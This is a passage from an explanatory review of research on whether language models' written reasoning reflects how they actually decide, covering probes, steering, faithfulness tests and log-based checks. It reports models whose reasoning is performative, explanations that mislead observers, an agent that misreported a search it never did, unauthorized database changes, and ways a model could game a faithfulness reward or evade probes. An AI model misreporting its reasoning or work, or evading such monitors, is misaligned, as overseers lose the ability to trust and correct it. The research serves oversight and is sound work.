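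An irrelevant record might help because writing it gives the network more runs before it has to output a path. The symbols might also work as a private code like the one Levy and colleagues describe, useful to the model but wrong when read as text. Consistency in the training data may also help, since accuracy fell when the researchers swapped a small share of the records and recovered when they swapped most of them.

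The experiment provides only limited evidence about ordinary language models. The models trained on swapped records never saw a record that matched its maze, so they had no reason to use the records' meaning. Ordinary models learn from human writing, in which explanations usually concern the question at hand. The researchers got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, but they again had to train it on swapped records. They also measured whether the records were valid, which does not test whether the path depends on them.

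Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, studied ordinary models without retraining them. They had one model write reasoning for multiple-choice questions, scrambled it, and gave it to a model that had to answer. In one of their main comparisons, accuracy was:

| What the answering model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% |
| Reasoning with all its words shuffled | 69.6% |
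| Reasoning shuffled in blocks of three words | 78.3% |
| Reasoning with its sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original reasoning | 84.2% |

Encyclopedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no benefit, so these models did need relevant content. The order of the argument made little difference. But Wang and Wei tested only finished text, and order may matter much more while a model is writing, since each new step can use the result of the last.

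*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion for calculations such as long multiplication. Keeping only the numbers and symbols in the steps made little difference, which suggests that the text mainly stored intermediate results. Similarly, a reader of the refund text could trust that the model uses "17 days" without assuming that it follows the rest of the sentence.

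### Where useless text comes from

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does little to remove useless steps. It makes every part of a successful output more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. Suppose the refund model counts the days twice and the second count never catches an error. Outputs with and without the second count get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor dropping it. If the second count is common in successful outputs, training may reinforce it. The model can also learn to find the answer without using its written reasoning, while still writing it out.

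Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked this process on 40 puzzles and calculation tasks. They cut the reasoning text off after each token and asked how probable the model's final answer already was. If *p*ₖ is that probability after *k* tokens, *p*_T is the probability after all *T* tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, then

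causal importance = average of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T) over all *k*

The value is zero if the answer is equally probable at every point. A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. The researchers first delete the answer wherever it appears in the text. Unlike the sufficiency of a single step, this measure concerns how complete the whole text is for an outside reader.

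Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct answers raised its accuracy, but the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where the trained model's reasoning had scored low on both measures, the version without reasoning did about as well, and on average slightly better. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

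Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, but the text may still have had an effect on some of them. Suppose the probability of approving a refund is 60% during the first half of the text and 95% from the day count onwards. Yu and colleagues' formula gives that text a score of only about 0.05 with natural logarithms, or 0.07 with base-2 logarithms. The score is an average, so it can be low even when one step shifted the decision considerably.

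Some training data contains reasoning that did not lead to the answer. Developers often have many questions with good answers but no worked solutions, so they show a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps in between. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model writing the steps can see the answer, but the student model that learns from them will have to work without it. The student may pick up the confident style of someone who already knows the conclusion.

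To measure how much the answer guides the writing, Peng and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty about each next token with the answer hidden and with it visible. A larger average difference means the visible answer steers the text more. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made the text share fewer words with the answer, but it also made the steering stronger. Searching only for leaked words would therefore have made these texts look like an improvement. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it, much as people told not to think of something keep checking whether they are thinking of it.

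Their own method has the model write an outline first, with labels such as "plan" and "inference" but no specific values, and then fill in the reasoning. This reduced all three of their measures of dependence on the answer. Student models trained on a refined version scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on text from a model told to hide the answer. But the outline doesn't remove the dependence entirely, because the model can still see the answer while it writes.

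### Rewarding causal importance

Since rewarding correct answers is not enough, Yu and colleagues added causal importance to the reward, measuring it at ten points in the text to save computation. Causal importance rose, sufficiency usually rose with it, and final accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward. Rewarding sufficiency also improved both measures. The model might have raised its sufficiency by copying the question into the reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and measured again.

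Worked examples also helped. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. Causal importance then reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Final accuracy was also higher.

These results are encouraging, but a model can earn a reward for causal importance without reasoning. The measure is highest when the final answer stays improbable until the last few tokens. A model could achieve this by working through the problem. It could also settle on an answer early, fill the space with irrelevant text, give a different answer whenever the evaluator cuts it off, and state its chosen answer at the end. The rise in sufficiency is evidence that the models weren't just filling the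 space with irrelevant text, since another model could use what the text contained. It doesn't rule out a model that writes a complete argument for a decision it made at the start. To detect that, an evaluator would need to look for the decision somewhere other than in the answers the model gives when interrupted.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

If the tests all measured faithfulness, training a model to do well on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three small models and two sets of questions. Among the tests that cut, replace, corrupt or paraphrase the text, training on one raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, scores would rise about half the time by chance, so the relationship between them is fairly weak.

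Some conflict between these tests is to be expected. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will keep its answer, which counts against it on that test. The same ability would help it keep its answer after a paraphrase. Sun and colleagues got more consistent transfer from training on a test that changes the model's weights to remove the knowledge behind a step, then checks whether the answer changes. This training improved results on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons.

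The tests also give different results about where in a text the important steps are. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that later steps mattered more on average. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps to look for a "reasoning horizon", where their influence peaks. According to Basu and Chakraborty, it found that this influence disappears about 70–85% of the way through the text.

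Tests that alter the reasoning can also agree poorly with human labels. *CASE* (2026) uses early answering and filler as its main tests because an earlier study ranked them among the most reliable. But in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), early answering's kappa with human labels on algebra problems was only 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly below zero for a GPT-4o model. Adding mistakes did better, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.54 depending on the model. An LLM judge that only read the text and assessed its faithfulness did better than either test, at 0.45 to 0.67.

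Angdembay and colleagues found that the same benchmark's deletion test did worse than chance. The test removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, and a larger change is supposed to mean more faithful text. Its AUROC was 0.349, so it ranked a text that people had labelled *unfaithful* above one they had labelled faithful about 65% of the time.

They think that the test penalises models that have really solved the problem, because such a model can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that relies on a particular justification may fail without it. The scores fit this account. Among correct answers, texts labelled faithful averaged 0.23 and those labelled as after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.41.

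None of the deletion or structural measures tested did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, to which people had given 69% of their "unfaithful" labels. (The share is 52% in an earlier release of the benchmark.) An LLM judge did better, but its AUROC fell from 0.83 on correct answers to 0.68 on wrong ones. Researchers often run corruption tests only on correct answers, so the tests may rarely be tried on the cases where an evaluator most needs them.

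Flaws in the human labels may partly explain these results. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that such labels are useful only if people can tell whether a text reflects the model's internal reasoning. There is some reason to doubt that they can, because the readers who tried to identify which sentences mattered did little better than guessing. People may also be quicker to call reasoning unfaithful when they know that its answer is wrong.

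*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate calculations the model must have made. It labels 3,066 reasoning texts from ten models without relying on readers' impressions. Most existing measures performed close to chance. The best AUROC was 0.70 for whole texts and 0.59 for single steps. The two measures that achieved these scores each performed poorly in the other's setting, and both needed a lot of computation. These results are stronger evidence than the comparisons with human labels.

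Part of the trouble may be that edited text is unnatural. A competent refund model would almost never write that 3 March to 20 March is 47 days. When an evaluator inserts that sentence, the test partly measures how the model handles text that contradicts the question. It also matters whether the model can keep writing before it answers, because it has no room to correct the mistake if it must answer immediately. Resampling avoids unnatural text by letting the model write its own alternatives, but it requires far more runs.

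Even a perfect test of causal importance would pass the refund model that miscounts 47 days. It would also pass the model whose answer depends on the count but which accepts the scuffed box because the customer is a premium member. Editing the text could not reveal the membership's influence, because the text never mentions it.

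## Can a model's internal activity show whether it is still deliberating?

Interrupting a model's reasoning may not reveal a decision it made at the start, but the decision might still be detectable in the network's activations. These are the numbers each layer produces as it processes a token, and the network uses them in later layers and when processing later tokens. Researchers search the activations for the eventual answer while the question is still open in the text. If the model has already settled on its answer by then, the rest of the text is performative reasoning.

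### How an attention probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations. A linear probe looks at a single token, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability. An attention probe looks at every token so far and learns which ones to draw on. In a simple version, if *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, then

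*a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *h*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*q* · *h*ₛ)

score for answer *k* = Σₜ *a*ₜ (*v*ₖ · *h*ₜ)

Training sets *q*, which determines the weight *a*ₜ that each token gets, and *v*ₖ, which picks out signs of answer *k*.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as the models answered four-option questions. Each probe was trained to predict the option the model would eventually choose, whether or not that option was correct. The researchers cut each training response at a random point and gave the probe only the activations up to that point, so it learned to predict from partial reasoning.

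The attention probe predicted R1's final answer to general-knowledge questions 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the responses. A linear probe scored 32%, barely above the chance rate of about 28%, so the answer seems to be readable only at particular tokens. A probe trained on random labels also scored 28%. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that their probe reads the answer from R1's activations rather than computing it, but the control is weak because a classifier trained on random labels would fail regardless of how much it could compute.

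Two other methods give a better comparison. The first is the early-answering test, which Boppana and colleagues call forced answering, applied at the same points in the text. In the second, they give the partial text to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask it to name the option the model seems to be heading for. They tell it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" when in doubt.

### Easy questions and hard ones

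The researchers used MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On the science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

Their measure of performativity compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rise. They take the difference between the two slopes at each twentieth of the text, then average these differences. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole text while the monitor's rises from 40% to 90%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so the measure is 0.40.

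| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On one recall question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

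Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the monitor's instructions, because someone who just answered the question would often have predicted R1's choice too. The measure therefore concerns what the text discloses. A low score is also ambiguous, because a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin would score zero.

How easy a question is also depends on the model. Among smaller models trained to imitate R1, the probe's average accuracy on recall questions ranged from 55% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to 73% for the largest (32 billion). The smallest model's answer became readable mainly in the second half of its reasoning.

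Software can use a probe's confidence to decide when to stop the reasoning. For R1, stopping at 95% confidence on recall questions cut tokens by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On science questions, stopping at 80% confidence cut tokens by 50% and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of up to 80% for recall and 30% for science.) So even on the hard science questions, where R1's performativity was close to zero, much of the text added little accuracy.

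Scalena and colleagues found that when a model's answer settles depends more on the model family than on the question's difficulty. Gemma 4's answer typically settled after 13–23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B's after 43–68%. But the researchers excluded every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning, the kind on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. This exclusion may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

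### Are changes of mind real?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". These phrases don't seem to be only for show, because in R1 and GPT-OSS such shifts were less common when the model was internally certain. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe stayed at or above 90% confidence throughout. Those responses contained 0.020 such shifts per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference.

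The abstract's claim that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts is too strong. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that about 85% of its changes of mind came in the less confident responses, but those responses also contained over 70% of its steps.

In one of those responses, the internal and written changes coincided. R1 was answering a question about Python 3 but reasoned from Python 2 syntax, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the wrong option. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and the probe's reading switched. However, the researchers found no general rule about timing. On recall questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as in stretches without one. This did not hold on science questions, and other window lengths gave different results.

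A written change of mind is therefore some evidence that the model had not yet settled on an answer. A single "wait" is not reliable evidence, though, because Scalena and colleagues found that hedging and rechecking were also frequent after the answer had settled.

### Decisions before the first word

The closest case to a refund decision is a model's choice of whether to use a tool, such as a weather service. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of two small reasoning models just before they wrote their first reasoning token. On two sets of requests, the probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models. The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered by the end.

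A probe can accurately predict what a model will do before the model has decided. It may only be detecting whether the available tools include a suitable one, which is a fact about the request that largely determines a competent model's choice. Similarly, a probe that detected "17 days" and "unmarked" in the refund file would predict approval before the model had weighed anything.

The researchers therefore also changed the activations, a technique called steering. They subtracted the average activations before a choice not to use a tool from the average before a choice to use one. Then they added a multiple of this difference, *v*, while the model worked:

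*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A negative α pushes the model away from using a tool. At the strongest settings, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on its direction, the model and the requests. An unrelated difference, taken from a true-or-false task, reversed none.

The reasoning text often changed to fit the new choice. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control, one model normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control and set the volume to 100. Nothing in the text indicated that steering had caused the change. But the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the activity before the reasoning.

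### The decision or the next word?

Text that weighs several possible answers has to name them, and just before the model writes each name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. For example, if the refund model has written "One could" and is about to write "refuse because the box is scuffed", a probe might detect "refuse" even though the model is on course to approve the refund.

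In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) use a method they call emission-controlled probing to separate the candidate a model names next from its final answer. They train two probes of the same design on the same tokens, one to predict each. They use puzzles with several candidates and keep only correct solutions in which the model names a wrong candidate before the right one. They test the probes at the token just before the first wrong candidate's name.

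For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Accuracy on the final answer rose only shortly before the model wrote it in the conclusion, from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

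The figure for the final answer is probably low because Llama had no answer for the probe to read until it had worked through the steps, not because the probe missed an early decision. Llama did no better than chance on these puzzles when it had to answer directly. The researchers also planted an artificial answer signal in Qwen's activations, and the probe detected it at a tenth of full strength, though a natural signal might take another form.

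Their own counterexample came from Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, this time with an attention probe that covered all the preceding text. The table gives accuracy above each probe's baseline, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles | 73 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23 | 63 |

On MMLU, the probe could predict the model's final answer before the text had mentioned any option, scoring 40 points above the baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time. It was therefore detecting something about the model's choice, not just identifying the correct answers.

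The two settings differed in model, task, positions and type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles. The type of probe is an obvious possible explanation for the result, because the puzzle experiments used the activations at one token, and Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes also failed to decode final answers. The difference in tasks could explain it just as well, since models can often answer MMLU questions from memory.

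### When the internal and written answers coincide

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two answers step by step in nine open-weight models on seven sets of questions. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into word probabilities using the model's own output stage, so no probe has to be trained. As an example of what such tools can find, *MicroLens* (2026) reports that "Canberra" already ranked first at the question mark, long before the model mentioned Australia in its reasoning.

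Li and colleagues count a model as internally committed when the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3, and count the text as having reached that answer once it appears there. Their score is the share of steps at which these two measures match. If a model commits at step 3 of 10 and the answer first appears in the text at step 8, the measures differ from step 3 to step 7, and the score is 50%. The score averaged 61.9% over all models and question sets, and individual results ranged from 4% to 92%.

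Both signals are crude. A model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted, and text that only lists the correct answer among other options can count as having reached it.

The researchers also report that 58.0% of the mismatches they detected came after the model had committed to an answer. However, a step can meet their definition without commitment, because the definition requires only that the two signals disagree and that the probability moves by less than 0.02. For example, the probability could stay near zero after the text had named the answer. When they examined 1,704 of these steps more closely, the average probability was 0.85 and the favored answer never changed, so many of the steps probably do follow commitment.

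Early commitment by itself is a poor measure of performative reasoning. Li and colleagues measured it as the share of responses in which the correct answer's probability passed the threshold by the halfway point. Across 56 combinations of model and question set, its correlation with the agreement score was only 0.05. Noise in the two measures could produce such a weak correlation, but there is also good reason to expect one, because agreement depends on the delay between reaching a decision and stating it. A refund model that decides immediately and opens with "Approve" commits early and agrees perfectly with its text, while one that decides at step 6 of 10 and announces it at step 10 commits late and scores 60%.

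Agreement also tended to be lower where reasoning text improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42), but this relationship disappeared when the researchers left out one set of planning puzzles.

### Readable, used and settled

These studies support three different claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. An answer is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations. The model *uses* that information if changing it changes the answer. The model is *committed* if further reasoning would not change the answer.

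Researchers can decode information from a model's activations even if that information doesn't determine its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work that recovered correct answers from a model's activations when its reasoning had ended in wrong answers. *ChainSearch* (2026) found directions in the activations that were associated with correct reasoning, but steering along them brought no consistent improvement. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before one candidate's name and inserted them before another's. The model then named the first candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations unchanged.

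A probe can also predict a model's answer from its internal activity while that answer is still open to change. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. Probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the models wrote any reasoning (AUROC of 0.99 or higher), and replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers.

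It is hard to show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Cox and colleagues reversed many answers by steering along their probes' directions, and far fewer by steering equally hard in unrelated directions, at least in the larger models. But they also steered the tokens in which the model gave its answer, so they may partly have changed the answer's wording directly. They had little success with the one reasoning model they tested. Li and colleagues removed the correct answer's direction from the activations, which changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases, but in some of their examples the output became repeated fragments of a word. Han and colleagues' steering failed its preliminary check, changing none of 400 answers, and they drew no conclusion from it.

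An experiment on the refund model could connect the three claims. Researchers would look for moments when the model is about to write "refuse" but a probe predicts approval, so that the next word can't explain the probe's prediction. They would then push the activations towards refusal, and stop well before the model writes its decision. For comparison, they would push equally hard in an irrelevant direction, and in one that changes only the next word. They would also have to show that their method can change a decision, and decide in advance how large an effect would count. If the decision changed only when they pushed towards refusal, the model was probably using the information the probe detected.

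To test whether the model has committed to a decision, evaluators would let it continue many times from the same moments without intervening. In other runs, they would insert an argument for refusal. If the model approves in nearly all the undisturbed runs, it has settled the matter for practical purposes. The runs with the argument would show how firmly it holds to that decision.

### Who can use a probe, and where

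To use a probe, an evaluator needs access to the model's activations, which in practice requires open weights or the developer's cooperation. A customer using a closed model could not use a probe, but could use forced answers if the provider allowed them.

Probes also need examples to learn from. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on recall questions and applied them unchanged to hard science questions, where average accuracy was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. Further training on 19 science questions made almost no difference. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on competition maths to recognize when a model had settled on an answer. These probes also worked on logic puzzles and science questions, but on some question sets they signalled a settled answer too early in about a fifth of the responses. All these tasks end in a single answer that a program can check. An agent that takes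 dozens of actions may have no single moment of commitment for a probe to detect.

Where the evaluator looks in the text also matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a probe placed at the end of the reasoning may pick up a reason the model has just written down. If a probe finds "within 30 days" after the refund model has written those words, that doesn't show that the deadline was the reason from the start.

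Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalizing models during training when a probe can read the decision before the reasoning begins. The penalty might produce models that decide later, but it could also teach them to encode an early decision in a form the probe can't read.

### An early answer and a true explanation

Performative reasoning presents a question as open when the model has already settled on an answer, but the reasons it gives may still be true. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a problem about which of five students was fastest, the correct answer had a probability of 0.97 from the first step. The model still calculated every student's average speed correctly, so someone checking the answer could rely on those steps.

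Cox and colleagues point out that reasoning from an early belief saves computation when the belief is correct. When the belief is wrong, reasoning from it can lead a model to invent support for it. Scalena and colleagues add that the later text may be useful in ways their tests can't detect, such as helping with follow-up questions.

One refund model might follow the policy while another approves every premium member. If both decide early, a probe would detect "approve" in both before either wrote a word. A second probe, for premium membership, would probably detect that in both too, because each model has just read the customer's status in the file.

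## Which justifications can be checked against behaviour, records or proofs?

An evaluator can test a justification by using it to predict what the model does next, which requires neither open weights nor access to activations. A probe may find "approve" in both refund models before either starts writing, but if a premium member asks for a refund on day 45, the model that follows the policy will refuse and the one that approves every premium member will grant it. Some justifications also contain claims that an evaluator can compare with a log of the model's actions, and a few consist of steps that a program can check as a formal proof.

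### Predicting the next decision

If an explanation describes how a model decides, someone who reads it should get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call the improvement the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% gains 10 points, but one who starts at 95% can gain at most 5. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore also divide the gain by the largest possible improvement. In the first example that is 10/30, a normalised gain of about 33%.

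Suppose the shop's manager takes the model that approves every premium member and tests it on ten variations of the original case, all with premium customers. The request is late in four, the item is damaged in another four, and only the item's colour changes in the last two. A manager who expects the model to follow the policy predicts eight refusals, but the model approves all ten, so only two predictions are right. The model's explanation mentions only the deadline and the item's condition, so reading it changes none of the predictions and the gain is zero. The explanation "Premium members always get a refund" would have raised the manager's score to ten out of ten, a gain of 80 percentage points.

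The result depends on what the observer already expects. Someone who assumed that the model would repeat its first answer would be right all ten times without any explanation, but only twice after believing the policy reasons. The result also depends on which variations are tested. If all ten requests had met the policy, both explanations would have led to the same predictions, and the manager would have learned nothing about the influence of membership.

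Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two-way choices such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The variations on each case came from real data sets and differed from the original in one or two details. Five models acting as observers made predictions for 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

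A perfect score was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently on another run. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

### What a generic explanation can earn

An explanation can help an observer without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age and chest pain, it has named factors that most competent models would also consider in the next patient. Mayne and colleagues measured this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 30–36% to 28–33%, so another model's explanation provided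 about nine-tenths of the gain from the model's own.

They take the remaining difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, as evidence that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders do not. It appeared in all five model families, including Gemma 3, whose models write no separate reasoning text before they answer. This difference is the more relevant number for an evaluator who wants to know a model's own reasons and not just read sensible remarks about the case.

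An explanation can therefore score well with generic content, but usually not if it is vague. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small models two questions about the same encyclopedia passage. GPT-5-mini saw an explanation of each model's first answer and tried to predict that model's second answer. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. Others named the parts of the passage that had most influenced the answer, which a separate program had identified by altering the passage.

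| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 points |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| The most influential evidence, reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 points |

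The observer predicted more accurately with the clumsy template than with the fluent rewording, so it was responding to more than style. But much of the benefit again came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the remark that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which would help in predicting almost any careful model. The observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

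Step-by-step reasoning did not have the same advantage in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), where models answered yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. Reasoning and after-the-fact justifications helped observers about equally, by around 30 points when the observer was a weaker model and 15 when it was a stronger one. These gains may be inflated because observers could decline to guess, and a refusal apparently counted as a wrong prediction. The weaker observer scored only 40.5% on one set of questions before it saw any explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. If refusals were counted this way, an explanation that merely made an observer more willing to guess would raise its score.

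### Confidence without accuracy

In the same study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, first without an explanation and then with one. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance or to a second look at the question.

People did best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. A plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's answer could also mislead them. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Models newer than GPT-4 may explain themselves better, but the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy is a reason to score their predictions instead of asking them whether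 an explanation helped.

Even capable models sometimes write explanations that mislead observers about how they will behave. For the proprietary models that Mayne and colleagues list, explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in about 6–9% of cases. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting its explanation. The explanation was coherent, so the first case alone would not have revealed the problem.

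Most misleading explanations did not seem to conceal a social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 to 1.6 times as common if the new case changed the person's education, but no more common if it changed their sex, race or age. The models may have been poor at describing how they used the most relevant facts.

To do well on varied and well-chosen cases, a model has to give an explanation that fits its behaviour, but it need not have used the stated reasons when it made its decisions. A person who knows that they always order the soup can predict their next order without remembering how they chose the last one. The reasons don't have to be good either, since the refund model that openly favours premium members would get a perfect score. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their measure as a training reward. A model could then score higher by describing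 its decisions more accurately, or by adopting a cruder rule that is easier to describe.

### Comparing claims with a log

Evaluators can check a claim such as "I checked the order record" against a log of the model's tool calls. Predictions about other cases can't settle it, because the claim is about one occasion. *GroundEval* tests agents in a simulated company with 22,530 logged events. In one case, the agent DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether anyone had created a certain page on the company's wiki on 2 March 2026. The page existed and was one of eleven items that a proper search should have covered, but the agent never opened it and answered that there was no such page.

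Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, read the question and the agent's answer and scored it 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", Confluence being the wiki software. The program that scored the log gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. On questions about whether something is absent, the search counts for 70% of the total, so the combined score was

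0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191

The judges could not know what the agent had opened. This is only one example, and an evaluator with the correct answer would have rejected the response without a log. But the log shows why the agent failed, and it would have revealed the same shallow search even if the page had not existed and the agent's answer had happened to be right.

Judges catch more faults when they can see the record of an agent's actions, but they still miss many. *ContractEval* started with 200 correct records of agents following written procedures and made six faulty versions of each. On average, judges missed 58.4% of the 1,200 faults when they saw only the final output and 49.4% when they also saw the record. The best of them, GPT-5.4, missed 29.0% with the record and the same share when it had the full structure of expected steps. Almost all of those misses were the omitted and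 swapped steps described earlier. It caught more than 99% of the other faults, such as extra actions and wrong branches. An omission may be harder to notice because nothing in the record looks wrong.

ContractEval's matching program found every fault when people had checked the descriptions of both the expected and the actual steps. When a language model extracted the actual steps from the text, the program still correctly classified 98–100% of the records as faulty or clean, though it identified the kind of fault less reliably. The remaining obstacle is that somebody has to write down what the agent should have done.

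### How much a simple rule can catch

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the study of gates in airline and retail customer service, also compared judges with a very simple check of the log. It covered 2,160 simulated conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. In 11 of those, they found that the agent had changed the database in a way the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel.

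A GPT-4.1-mini judge could see the agent's tool calls but passed all 11, perhaps because the conversations ended politely. When given full transcripts instead of shortened ones, it still passed 10. A rule with no language model caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the log recorded one. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations.

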